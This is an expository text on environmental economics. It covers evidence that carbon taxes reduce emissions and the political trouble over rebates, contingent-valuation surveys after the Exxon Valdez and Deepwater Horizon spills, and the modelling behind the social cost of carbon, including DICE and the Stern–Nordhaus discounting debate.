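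The best evidence that carbon prices reduce emissions comes from Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*. They combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 schemes, all of which compared actual emissions with an estimate of what emissions would have been without the price. They found that at least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by 5% to 21%, or by 4% to 15% after correcting for publication bias. The same kind of correction reduces the estimated effects of nudges much more.

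Jessica Green's earlier review, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021), looked at 37 studies and concluded that carbon prices generally cut emissions by 0 to 2% a year. That is closer to the later review's result than it seems, because Green gives a yearly rate while the later review measures the whole drop after a scheme begins. A cut of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% in a decade. Neither review found cuts close to eliminating emissions. But most of the prices in these studies were low, and the later review doesn't yet reflect the recent sharp rises, according to *Carbon pricing works*, a statement from PIK, the German climate institute where several of the review's authors work. The studies therefore provide little evidence of what a price equal to the full damage would do.

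### Rebates that voters didn't believe in

Climate change harms the people who pay a carbon tax, but it also harms people in other countries and people not yet born. Voters therefore bear the whole cost of the tax and get only part of the benefit. Many economists want to ease that burden by returning the revenue in equal amounts. Suppose four people burn fuel that releases 1, 1, 2 and 6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tax of $50 a tonne raises $500, and each person gets $125 back. Three of the four get back more than they pay, and all four still save $50 in tax for each tonne they cut.

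France suspended a planned rise in its carbon tax in December 2018, after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests", who objected to the cost of fuel. A few months later, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked about 3,000 French people about a new version. It would add 50 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide to the tax and pay every adult 110 euros a year. Adults would gain if their heating and driving released less than about 2.2 tonnes a year. Douenne and Fabre estimated that about 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would. Most also believed wrongly that the policy would hurt the poor more than the rich, and most doubted that it would help the environment.

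When Douenne and Fabre told people whether they were likely to win or lose, opponents of the tax tended to dismiss the good news. People who did change their minds became much more likely to support the policy. Some of the pessimism may have been a reasonable political forecast rather than a miscalculation, if respondents expected the government to keep the tax and quietly drop the payment. But distrust of the government can't explain why people also misjudged who burns the most fuel.

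Canada put the policy into practice in 2019, when the federal government began charging for the carbon in fuel in provinces without a comparable system. It returned about 90% of the money to households. By 2024 the charge was 80 Canadian dollars a tonne, or nearly 18 cents on a litre of petrol. Matto Mildenberger and three co-authors surveyed Canadians before and after the charge began, and reported in 2022 that many didn't know about the rebate or thought it was much smaller than it was. Telling them the true amount did not increase their support and may have deepened the divide between the parties. The payment schedule probably didn't help, because drivers paid the charge each time they filled up but received the rebate in their bank accounts only four times a year.

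Canada's budget watchdog calculated that most households got back more than they paid directly. It also estimated that the average household could lose overall once lower wages and investment income were included, a figure that opponents of the charge quoted widely. That estimate left out the benefit of less climate damage, which is like counting the brick buyers' $450 loss but not the neighbours' $900 gain. The Conservative opposition promised to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. Large industrial emitters still pay. H2 Bulletin reports that global carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year, largely because of Canada's cut.

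Trading systems are less visible to voters, but they can also be defeated politically. In 2009 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to create one for carbon dioxide, but the Senate abandoned it a year later. Republicans attacked it as "cap-and-tax", although, as Schmalensee and Stavins point out, a Republican president had proposed the sulphur programme.

These defeats show that a government needs to know whether people will believe its offer, which the theory of external costs leaves out, but they don't show that the theory is wrong. Economists who modelled voters as working out their own gains and losses would have expected most of the French to welcome a policy that paid them.

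### Is "externality" the right word?

Some critics think the whole approach misdescribes climate change. In *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, discusses *Free Gifts*, by the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni. Battistoni accepts Coase's point that economists have no neutral reason to treat pollution differently from other goods. Unlike Coase, she concludes that if harm to others is everywhere, markets can't be presumed to give the best outcome, and who bears the harm depends on who has power. Condon adds that older law treated pollution as a wrong done to someone, regardless of whether it was efficient. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required regulators to protect public health, whether or not the benefits exceeded the costs.

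Condon also argues that carmakers developed the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases, only because the law threatened to shut them down. Before then, cutting those gases seemed ruinously expensive, so a regulator who compared costs and benefits would have overestimated the costs. On this view, the main task with climate change is to replace fossil fuels, and a tax that trims their use is a distraction.

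The practical argument is strong against anyone who thinks a carbon tax is enough, but weaker against the concept of an externality. Pigou listed scientific research among the activities whose benefits go partly to other people, so the same theory supports paying for new technology as well as taxing old technology. Calling something an externality also doesn't commit a government to a tax. The sulphur programme was also a legal limit, set without a proper estimate of benefits, and companies found much cheaper ways to meet it than the forecasts had assumed. Environmental economists had doubts too. Medema notes that Kneese, one of the founders of the field, complained in 1971 that its standard models, with two parties and no passage of time, were inadequate for real environmental problems.

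The moral argument is harder to answer. In Coase's example it doesn't matter much whether the rancher or the farmer pays, because they are neighbours in similar businesses who can strike a deal. Climate change also harms poor farmers on low-lying coasts, who did little to cause it. As with the woman and her woodland, they may be able to pay far less to prevent the harm than they would accept as compensation for losing their land to the sea. The theory of externalities has no rule for choosing between the two amounts.

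## The Exxon Valdez oil spill: pricing what no market sells

Before a government can charge for an external cost, someone has to estimate it in money. For soot, economists could multiply early deaths by a value per life. They had much less to base an estimate on when the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The oil spread along more than 1,000 miles of remote shoreline and killed an estimated 75,000 to 150,000 birds.

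### A coast most people will never visit

Fishing businesses could claim for their own lost income. Economists can estimate the value of lost boating and fishing trips from what visitors usually spend to get there. Jerry Hausman and two other economists valued the lost recreation in the Sound at about $4 million, or 36 cents per gallon spilled.

That figure leaves out everyone who was upset by the spill but had no plans to go to Alaska. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* explains that such people may want to preserve the place for later generations, or may feel responsible for looking after it. Economists call this passive-use value. It fits easily into the rational-choice model, because a person's ranking of options can include the state of a distant coast. But it is very hard to measure, because people can value a place this way without buying or doing anything.

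Until 1989, the US Interior Department's rules let officials count passive-use values only when they could not measure any use value. That year a federal court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use as well. Exxon's bill now depended partly on how much people in Ohio and Georgia valued the Sound.

### Asking 1,043 people to vote

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells. The State of Alaska, which was suing Exxon, commissioned Carson, Mitchell and colleagues to estimate the loss this way, and they reported the results in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992). They spent 18 months designing the survey, and in 1991 professional interviewers put it to 1,043 people across the country, three-quarters of those eligible in the sample. By chance the sample included no Alaskan households,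 so nearly all respondents were valuing a Sound far from where they lived.

Interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interview describing the choice. They showed maps and photographs, and gave the number of dead birds alongside the number that had lived there. They said the bird populations would recover within three to five years. They described a plan to prevent a second spill, which would otherwise almost certainly happen in the next ten years. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound, and the oil companies and every household would pay a one-off tax towards this. Finally, interviewers asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost her household a stated amount.

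The yes-or-no format matters because a person asked to name her own price may exaggerate to get the plan approved, or understate to keep her tax down. If the price is fixed and everyone would have to pay it, her best choice is to vote yes if the plan is worth that much to her and no if it isn't. This works only if she believes that her answer might affect the decision and that she would really have to pay the tax if the plan were approved.

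Each vote shows only whether someone's willingness to pay is above or below one amount, so the researchers assigned different amounts at random.

| Tax per household | Would vote for the plan |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

Interviewers then asked people who had said yes whether they would pay a higher amount, and asked the rest about a lower one. Carson and his co-authors fitted a curve to both sets of answers and estimated that the median household would pay $31. Multiplied by roughly 90 million English-speaking households, that comes to $2.8 billion.

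The median is an odd basis for a total. If three households would pay nothing, $30 and $300, the plan is worth $330 to them, but three times the median is only $90. Carson and his colleagues used the median because the mean depends heavily on how much the most willing households would pay, which the survey could not measure precisely. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) later reported a cautious mean of $53.60 a household, or $4.87 billion in total. It counts each household at the bottom of its range, so someone willing to pay between $30 and $60 counts as $30. About $22 of the $53.60 comes from the 9% of households that would apparently pay more than $250. Another method gave a total of $7.19 billion.

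Several other decisions also kept the estimate low. The researchers counted "not sure" as no and showed no pictures of oiled birds. They also asked what people would pay. In theory, they should have asked what people would accept as compensation for the damage, since the public already owned the Sound. That figure would probably have been much higher, as with the coffee mugs, but respondents tend to doubt that anyone would pay them for such a thing.

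However, people answering a survey don't hand over any money. A 2005 review by James Murphy and three co-authors compared hypothetical payments with real ones in 28 studies and found that the hypothetical payments were higher by a median of 35%. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce $2.8 billion to about $2.1 billion. But nobody can check whether the usual error applies here, because no market sells protection for Prince William Sound.

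Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion. It had also spent more than $2 billion on cleaning up and restoration.

### 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds

Exxon had been paying for its own research. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, described an experiment with 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migrating ducks and geese were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Each shopper then wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets.

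| Birds saved each year | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

William Desvousges later wrote that this result surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

Economists call this insensitivity to scope, and it is a serious problem for the utility model. Let W(n) be the most a person with income m would pay to save n birds. Then

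u(m − W(n), n) = u(m, 0)

because paying that much for the birds leaves her exactly as well off as keeping her money and losing them. If she prefers more living birds to fewer, W has to rise with n. It needn't rise in proportion, since the thousandth bird may matter less to her than the first. But if we take the averages literally, the first 2,000 birds are worth 4 cents each and the other 198,000 are worth 0.004 cents each. An official could also get almost any total she liked by changing how she divided up the question. If she asked about 100 separate ponds with 2,000 birds each and added up the answers, she would get $8,000 per household. If she asked about all the ponds at once, she would get $88.

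The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers discarded 29% of the answers, and the rest varied so much that the true average for 200,000 birds could have been about $37 higher than for 2,000. Defenders of contingent valuation also point out that the questionnaire described even the largest number as about 2% of the bird population, so all three numbers may have sounded small. In a comment on *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on the website LessWrong, a reader objects that someone who would give $100 to save ten swans can't give $1 million to save 100,000. Limited budgets explain why payments can't keep rising in proportion to the number of birds, but most households that would pay $80 could afford more than $88.

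In a second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, people also would pay no more to reduce the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone. When asked to name an amount, only 3% named $1,000 or more, but when the survey asked other people whether they would pay exactly $1,000, 34% said yes. This casts some doubt on the yes-or-no format, which was supposed to make people answer truthfully.

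Daniel Kahneman thought such answers express attitudes. In a 1999 article, he, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade suggested that a shopper who reads about the ponds pictures a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The amount she writes down reflects how strongly she feels about that picture and hardly depends on the number of birds. On this account, her concern is real, but she hasn't weighed the birds against other things she could buy.

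The Alaska survey suggests this can't be the whole explanation. Support for the plan fell as the tax rose, and richer people were willing to pay more. Only 3 of the 1,043 respondents said yes to an amount above 2% of their income. People seem to have thought about what they would give up, even if they thought much less carefully about what they would get for it.

### The Arrow–Solow panel and its critics

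The US government had to decide whether to allow such survey evidence in claims for oil-spill damage. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules, appointed a panel of five economists and a survey researcher. Two Nobel laureates chaired it, Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, who had described externalities as missing markets. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, January 1993) concluded that these surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court to assess damages, including lost passive use.

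The panel attached strict conditions. It said researchers should interview a random sample in person and ask people to vote on a plan with a stated cost. They should describe the plan accurately, check that people understood it, and choose the more cautious option when in doubt. Largely because of the bird study, the panel also wanted a scope test, in which separate groups read about different amounts of damage and researchers check whether their answers differ.

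The Alaska survey had already met most of these conditions, but it described only one level of damage, so it could not include a scope test. Respondents who expected the next spill to be worse than the first would pay more than others to prevent it. That is weak evidence of sensitivity to scope, because people who care more about the coast may also expect worse damage.

The panel did not end the argument. In their 1994 article *Contingent Valuation*, Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman wanted surveys to pass a stricter "adding-up" test, and they knew of none that had. Suppose one group would pay $88 to save 200,000 birds and another would pay $78 to save 20,000 of them. A third group, told that those 20,000 are already safe and paid for, should offer about $10 to save the other 180,000.

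Diamond and Hausman also complained that hardly anyone outside Exxon's team and Kahneman's had run scope tests on separate groups. Richard Carson replied in his review *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, where he found more than 30 such tests. In many of them, people said they would pay more for a larger amount of the good. But a study can pass a scope test and still fail an adding-up test, so his reply didn't fully answer their criticism.

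Almost twenty years later, Hausman (2012) recalled in *Contingent Valuation* that he had once been dubious about the method while Diamond thought it hopeless, and said he now agreed with Diamond. He argued that people still overstated what they would pay, gave very different answers when asked what they would accept, and failed tests of scope. He thought many were inventing answers "on the fly". Until researchers solved these problems, he wrote, the surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making".

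Timothy Haab and three colleagues replied in *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013) that dismissing the method was unwarranted, but they did not aim to show that the debate was settled in its favour. The adding-up dispute continued in 2015, when Desvousges and two co-authors published a new test. John Whitehead, one of Haab's co-authors, criticised it. Whitehead (2024) admits one mistake in that criticism but says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged.

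### The Gulf of Mexico

The largest survey of this kind followed the explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, which released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop et al., 2017) describes more than three years of preparation and face-to-face interviews with 3,656 adults. Kevin Boyle, one of Bishop's 19 co-authors, had worked on the bird study for Exxon. Respondents voted on whether to pay a one-off tax of between $15 and $435 for a programme to prevent the damage from another such spill.

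This time the researchers included a scope test. One group read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other read about these and about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. At every tax level, more people voted for the programme when it prevented the longer list of injuries. On a cautious estimate, the average household would pay $136 to prevent the shorter list and $153 to prevent the longer one. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion.

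Bishop and his co-authors report that formal statistical tests supported the result. But the $17 difference is only about 12% of the lower figure and, based on the published margins of error, less than twice its standard error. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) remarks that willingness to pay was not much higher for the larger set of injuries. The average in the bird study also rose by 10% between the smallest and largest groups. The Gulf survey did better mainly because its much larger sample made a small difference detectable. The comparison is a little unfair, since the longer list of injuries didn't describe a hundred times as much damage. But theory doesn't specify how much extra the dolphins and corals should be worth, so a scope test can show whether answers change, but not whether they change by the right amount. Lopes and Kipperberg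 (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about Arctic oil spills of four different sizes, and their main analysis gave an ambiguous result.

BP's settlement does not confirm the survey's $17.2 billion estimate either. Conversable Economist compares the estimate with the $20.8 billion that BP agreed to pay in 2016, and raises the possibility that the survey's designers steered it towards the likely legal outcome. However, only $8.8 billion of the settlement, about half the survey's figure, was for damage to natural resources. The reasons for that amount are confidential.

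### Wine, keyboards and social security numbers

People might be expected to struggle to price a coral reef if they have never thought about it before. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), found a similar problem with ordinary shop goods. They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Each student had a chance to buy one product for real, under a random-price rule that gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

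The digits carry no information about wine or keyboards, so they should not have affected the bids. The table shows average bids for four of the products, with the students divided into fifths by their digits.

| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
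| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Psychologists call this anchoring. Although the size of the bids was arbitrary, their order was consistent. In every fifth, students bid more on average for the keyboard than for the trackball and more for the rare wine than for the average one. More than 95% of students ranked these pairs the same way.

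Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with only a rough range in mind. Suppose a student thinks the average wine is worth between $5 and $30 and the rare one between $10 and $50. Her digits are 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle. Either answer would be reasonable. If she happens to say yes, she must then value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent. An economist who saw only her later choices would find them orderly. The same three researchers make this point in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, where they ask why demand in real markets looks so stable if valuations are so easy to change. Becker had already shown that shoppers who choose at random can produce a normal demand curve.

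In a second experiment, 132 people at MIT listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise and then said how much money they would want to hear it again. People who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. They all knew what they were pricing, so lack of information can't explain the difference.

This pattern may help to explain the bird study. Each shopper saw only one number of birds and had nothing to compare it with. Most would presumably have offered more to save more birds if they had seen all three numbers. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the study by Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle notes that shoppers in a market usually see the alternatives side by side. Letting survey respondents do the same would put their answers in a sensible order, but the first amount, and therefore the total,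 could still be arbitrary.

The Alaska survey also shows signs of anchoring. The share of people who would pay $30 was 45% among those first asked about $10, 52% among those first asked about $30, and 60% among those first asked about $60. Carson and colleagues thought that people who accepted the first price might reject a higher one because they suspected the government would waste the extra money. They also thought that people who rejected the first price might distrust a cheaper offer, but that would make the 60% figure too low, and it is already the highest of the three. Their estimates barely changed when they used only the answers to the first question, but the first amount could have influenced those answers too.

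### Smaller effects in later experiments

Each average in the wine table comes from only 11 students, and later experiments found weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment. The anchor moved answers in the same direction, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

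Maniadis and his co-authors also explained why a striking first result often shrinks. Suppose that one in ten of the surprising effects researchers look for is real, and that an experiment detects an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. Of 1,000 such experiments, 80 will find a real effect and 45 will find one that doesn't exist. A significant finding then has an 80/125, or 64%, chance of being true. A few independent replications can raise that chance greatly.

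In 2021, Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis and found that anchors had a moderate average effect on what people would pay or accept. Anchoring therefore seems to be real, but a threefold difference in bids is probably far from typical. People appear to have a rough idea of what a bottle of wine is worth to them. They have had much less practice at valuing a distant coast, so we should expect their answers about it to be less stable.

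### A rough number or none

How much an error in the estimate matters depends on what the estimate is for. When a court orders a company to pay compensation, any error makes the company pay too much or too little, so Exxon had good reason to object to a method that gave anything from $2.8 billion to $7.2 billion from the same answers. A government deciding whether to prevent a spill can tolerate much larger errors. Escort ships that cost $500 million and prevented such a spill would be worth having at either figure.

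Hausman, a critic of the surveys, prefers to leave such questions to Congress or have experts estimate the cost of restoring the habitat. That cost at least gives a figure above zero without asking anyone to price a bird. But it doesn't show whether the restoration is worth the money, and the loss of a few snails would look like a very serious injury if they were expensive to bring back.

Leaving out passive use in effect values it at zero, which would be right only if nobody outside Alaska cared about the Sound, and hardly anybody believes that. Counting only lost recreation would have put the public's loss at about $4 million, too little to justify much spending on prevention. The US Coast Guard introduced a programme much like the one in the survey, and justified its cost using the amount Exxon had paid in the settlement. A tanker later had trouble steering after leaving Valdez, and was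 about 100 feet from the rocks when its escort ship pushed it clear.

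## Climate damage and the social cost of carbon

The Exxon Valdez surveys put a monetary value on the damage one tanker did to one coast, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does a little damage almost everywhere for centuries. Economists have been estimating the total cost of that damage since the early 1990s, but the leading journals published very little about it for most of that time.

### Fifty-seven articles out of 77,000

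For *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?* (2019), Andrew Oswald and Nicholas Stern searched nine general economics journals for the words "climate", "carbon" and "warming", then removed unrelated results by hand, such as articles on the climate of industrial relations. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the field's most cited journal, had published no articles on climate change. The nine journals together had published 57 such articles out of about 77,000, or one in 1,350, according to *Economics research and climate change* (Gaeta, Ghinoi and colleagues, 2021).

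Oswald and Stern suspected that few economists write about climate change because few others do, and economists need to please the referees who judge their articles. This would be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change.

Specialist journals published much more on climate change. Gaeta and colleagues found 3,364 publications mentioning it in 190 leading economics outlets between 1974 and early 2021. *Ecological Economics* alone had 559, compared with 22 in the *American Economic Review*. Even across all 190 outlets, such publications made up more than 2% of the total only from 2018.

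The leading journals have since published more on climate change. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* carried a large study of deaths from heat and cold in 2022 and a much-discussed estimate of total climate damage in 2026. In *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, Gomes classified 11,356 articles that seven top journals published from 2000 to 2024. The environment, a broader category than climate change, accounted for 271 of them (2.4%), compared with 308 for economic history.

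Students may also learn little about climate damage. Gills and Morgan (2020), in *Teaching Climate Complacency*, complain that many introductory textbooks contain almost nothing on the environment and that the others add it as a specialist topic. Students first learn how well markets work and are then taught that pollution is an externality with a known remedy, which suggests that the problem is under control. Gills and Morgan also object that textbooks describe an economy without physical limits. The standard chapter on externalities usefully teaches students how to tax a harm, but they can finish it without learning how large the harm from climate change is. Economists' estimates of that harm differ enormously.

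### From output to warming and back

William Nordhaus of Yale built the first model to join the economy and the climate in one set of equations, and shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2018. *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* (Bilal and Stock, 2025) describes his 1992 model, DICE, as a standard model of economic growth combined with five equations for carbon and heat.

In DICE, workers and machines produce the world's output, Y. People consume some of it and invest the rest in more machines. Production also releases carbon dioxide:

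E = σ(1 − μ)Y

where σ is the emissions per dollar of output and μ is the share of emissions that climate policy prevents. If world output is $100 trillion and each dollar releases 0.4 kilograms, emissions are 40 billion tonnes a year without a policy. They are 36 billion if the policy prevents a tenth.

The oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide, and the rest stays in the air and traps heat. The oceans also absorb heat, so the full warming takes a long time to arrive.

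Warming then reduces output. The damage function converts warming into a share of output lost. In the version of DICE that Nordhaus used around 2017, it was

D = 0.00236 × T²

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since before the industrial era. Warming of 2°C therefore costs 0.9% of world output, and 3°C costs 2.1%. With less output, people have less to consume and invest, and the next period begins.

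Finally, a computer finds the saving rates and emission cuts that maximize total utility over time, with later utility discounted. This is the life-cycle saver's problem on a world scale, with one imaginary household representing everyone. Preventing another tonne of emissions is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the damage that tonne would do.

In 1992 the best policy by this test allowed warming to exceed 3°C by 2100, with a carbon tax that rose from $5 to $20 a tonne over the century. This result relied on very rough estimates of damage. Nordhaus had called his own early estimate, a loss of 1–2% of world output at 3°C of warming, an "informed hunch", according to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*.

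### The price of one more tonne

The social cost of carbon is the present value, in money, of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists run a model twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions now, and compare the damage in each later year. If the extra tonne does D₁ dollars of damage next year, D₂ the year after and so on, then

SCC = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

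where r is the discount rate. In a model with no other market failures, the best Pigouvian tax on carbon equals this number.

The discount rate makes a large difference over such long periods. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years' time is worth about $138 today at a rate of 2%, because $138 invested at 2% would grow to $1,000 by then. At 5%, it is worth about $8.

Suppose a tonne of emissions does $2 of damage next year, and the damage grows by 1% a year forever as the economy grows. The present value of all the damage, in dollars, is 2/(r − 0.01), where r is the discount rate. The same damage therefore gives a social cost of carbon of $200 at a discount rate of 2%, $100 at 3% and $50 at 5%.

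### Stern against Nordhaus

Economists often build the discount rate from three numbers:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate for discounting future utility just because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

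In his 2006 review for the British government, Stern set ρ at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. He concluded that unchecked climate change would be as bad as losing at least 5% of consumption forever, and perhaps 20%, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1% of output a year. Nordhaus used 1.5% for ρ, 2 for η and growth of about 2%, which gives a discount rate of 5.5%. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's.

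When Nordhaus put Stern's near-zero discount rate on future welfare (ρ) into the DICE climate-economy model in 2007, the optimal carbon tax rose about tenfold. Much of the dispute was therefore about ethics and interest rates rather than the climate.

Stern argues that people should not count for less because they are born later. In the life-cycle model, δ describes a woman's impatience about her own old age, which she is entitled to, but a person born in 2120 has no say in how much today's voters discount her welfare.

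Nordhaus replied that society has other ways to help future generations. A government could spend $138 now to prevent $1,000 of damage in a century. If it invested the $138 at 5% instead, it would have about $18,000 to give people then. This is a good argument if somebody makes the investment and leaves it alone for a hundred years, and if money can make up for what warming destroys.

Nordhaus also showed that very low discounting has odd results of its own. He calculated that if scientists found a flaw in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards, Stern's method would justify spending more than half of a year's world consumption today to remove it.

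Nordhaus chose his discount rate to match market returns, a form of revealed preference. But many employees save at whatever rate their retirement plan sets by default, so market returns are weak evidence even of how people value their own future.

Most economists have ended up between the two. Moritz Drupp and three co-authors surveyed about 200 experts on discounting, and the median recommended rate was 2%. Bilal and Stock think the profession has settled on values close to the risk-free interest rate.

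The number η reduces the weight on damage to future people because they will probably be richer. By the same logic, damage to poor people today should get more weight. If η is 1, a dollar lost by someone who lives on a tenth of the average income counts ten times as much as a dollar lost by an average person. DICE has only one household, so it leaves out this difference. According to Bilal and Stock, accounting for inequality tends to double the social cost of carbon.

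### Six degrees for 8.5% of output

The damage function in the 2017 version of DICE gives a loss of 8.5% of output at 6°C of warming. In an economy growing at 2% a year, that is less than five years' growth. Yet the world has not been that warm for millions of years. Martin Weitzman of Harvard proposed a damage function that gives about the same loss at 2°C but a 50% loss at 6°C. Nobody has observed an economy at 6°C, so there are no data to show which function is right.

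Weitzman's more famous argument, published in 2009, concerned the chance of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000, a 2% chance of a loss of 10,000 and a 0.4% chance of a loss of 100,000. These add 100, 200 and 400 to the expected loss. Each worse outcome adds more because the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks. If this pattern continues without end, the expected loss has no limit. A model that uses only the most likely amount of warming leaves out most of the expected loss.

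Nordhaus answered that Weitzman's result depends on special assumptions, above all that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People would then pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and they don't behave that way about asteroids. Nordhaus was right that expected losses need not be infinite. But even if they are finite, unlikely disasters can account for most of the expected damage, which was Weitzman's practical point.

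Robert Pindyck of MIT argued in 2013 that modellers could get almost any result by choosing the discount rate and the damage function, and that the models therefore gave a false impression of precision. He later asked experts about the chances of very large losses, an approach that still relies on guesswork but does so openly. Their answers implied an average social cost of carbon of $200 or more, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and focused on the most confident experts.

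In 2022 Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argued that such models are the wrong tool for immense risks. They also objected that the models usually assume everything except carbon is priced correctly, and leave out how clean technologies get cheaper as people use them. They proposed that governments agree on a limit to warming and then look for the best way to stay below it. This avoids pricing every kind of damage, but somebody still has to choose the limit and can get it wrong, as Congress did when it set the sulphur cap much too high.

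The models also differ on whether warming makes the world poorer once or slows its growth. If warming lowers output once by 0.2%, the world ends up 0.2% poorer. If it lowers yearly growth from 2% to 1.8%, the world is 18% poorer after a century. Bilal and Stock describe a 2015 study by Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz in which the social cost of carbon was $33 under the first assumption and $220 under the second. Bilal and Stock think the evidence favours lasting losses of output without a permanent fall in growth, but admit that a few decades of data aren't enough to be sure.

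Early models also left out most things without a market price. Economists now estimate that deaths from temperature add between $36 and $221 a tonne to the social cost of carbon, but they rarely include lost species, crime or political unrest. They also usually leave out tipping points, such as the release of methane from thawing ground. In 2021 Simon Dietz and three co-authors modelled several tipping points together and found that these raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling it.

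Nordhaus has responded to some of these criticisms. In 2017 he put the social cost of carbon at $31 a tonne, several times his first figure. In the 2023 version of DICE, which he built with Lint Barrage, estimated damage from 3°C of warming rose from 2.1% of output to 3.1%, including an allowance for tipping points. The best policy in that version kept warming in 2100 below 3°C. The critics were right that the early models left out a lot, and much of what Nordhaus added later raised the estimates.

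### What US officials have counted

The US government adopted its first common value in 2010, at $21 a tonne, using DICE and two similar models. The first Trump administration replaced the later versions with values of about $1 to $7, mainly by counting only damage inside the United States and also using a 7% discount rate. In 2021 the Biden administration restored the earlier method, which by then gave $51.

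In 2023 the EPA published a new central value of $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020. It used a 2% discount rate and averaged the results of three methods of estimating damage. One method summarized earlier studies, and the other two combined separate estimates of effects on such things as crops, deaths and energy use. The three results were nearly the same at 2%. The average was $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

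Kevin Rennert and colleagues built one of the bottom-up models. They estimated $185 of damage a tonne at a 2% discount rate, of which about $90 came from deaths, $84 from farming, $9 from energy for heating and cooling, and $2 from rising seas. They scaled the value of a life to national income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counted for a tenth as much as an American death. Someone who objects to this scaling will find the total too low. Deaths and farming make up nearly all of the total, so an error in either would change it a lot.

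The second Trump administration disbanded the group that maintained the government's common value for the social cost of carbon. When it repealed vehicle emission standards in 2026, it counted no climate damage.

| Estimate | Method | Discounting | Dollars a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, 2010 | DICE and two similar models | 3% | 21 |
| US government, 2021 | updated versions of the same models | 3% | 51 |
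| Rennert and colleagues, 2022 | four kinds of damage added up | 3% | 80 |
| Rennert and colleagues, 2022 | four kinds of damage added up | 2% | 185 |
| EPA, 2023 | average of three methods | 2% | 190 |
| Bilal and Känzig, 2026 | national temperature and income | ρ = 2% | 149 |
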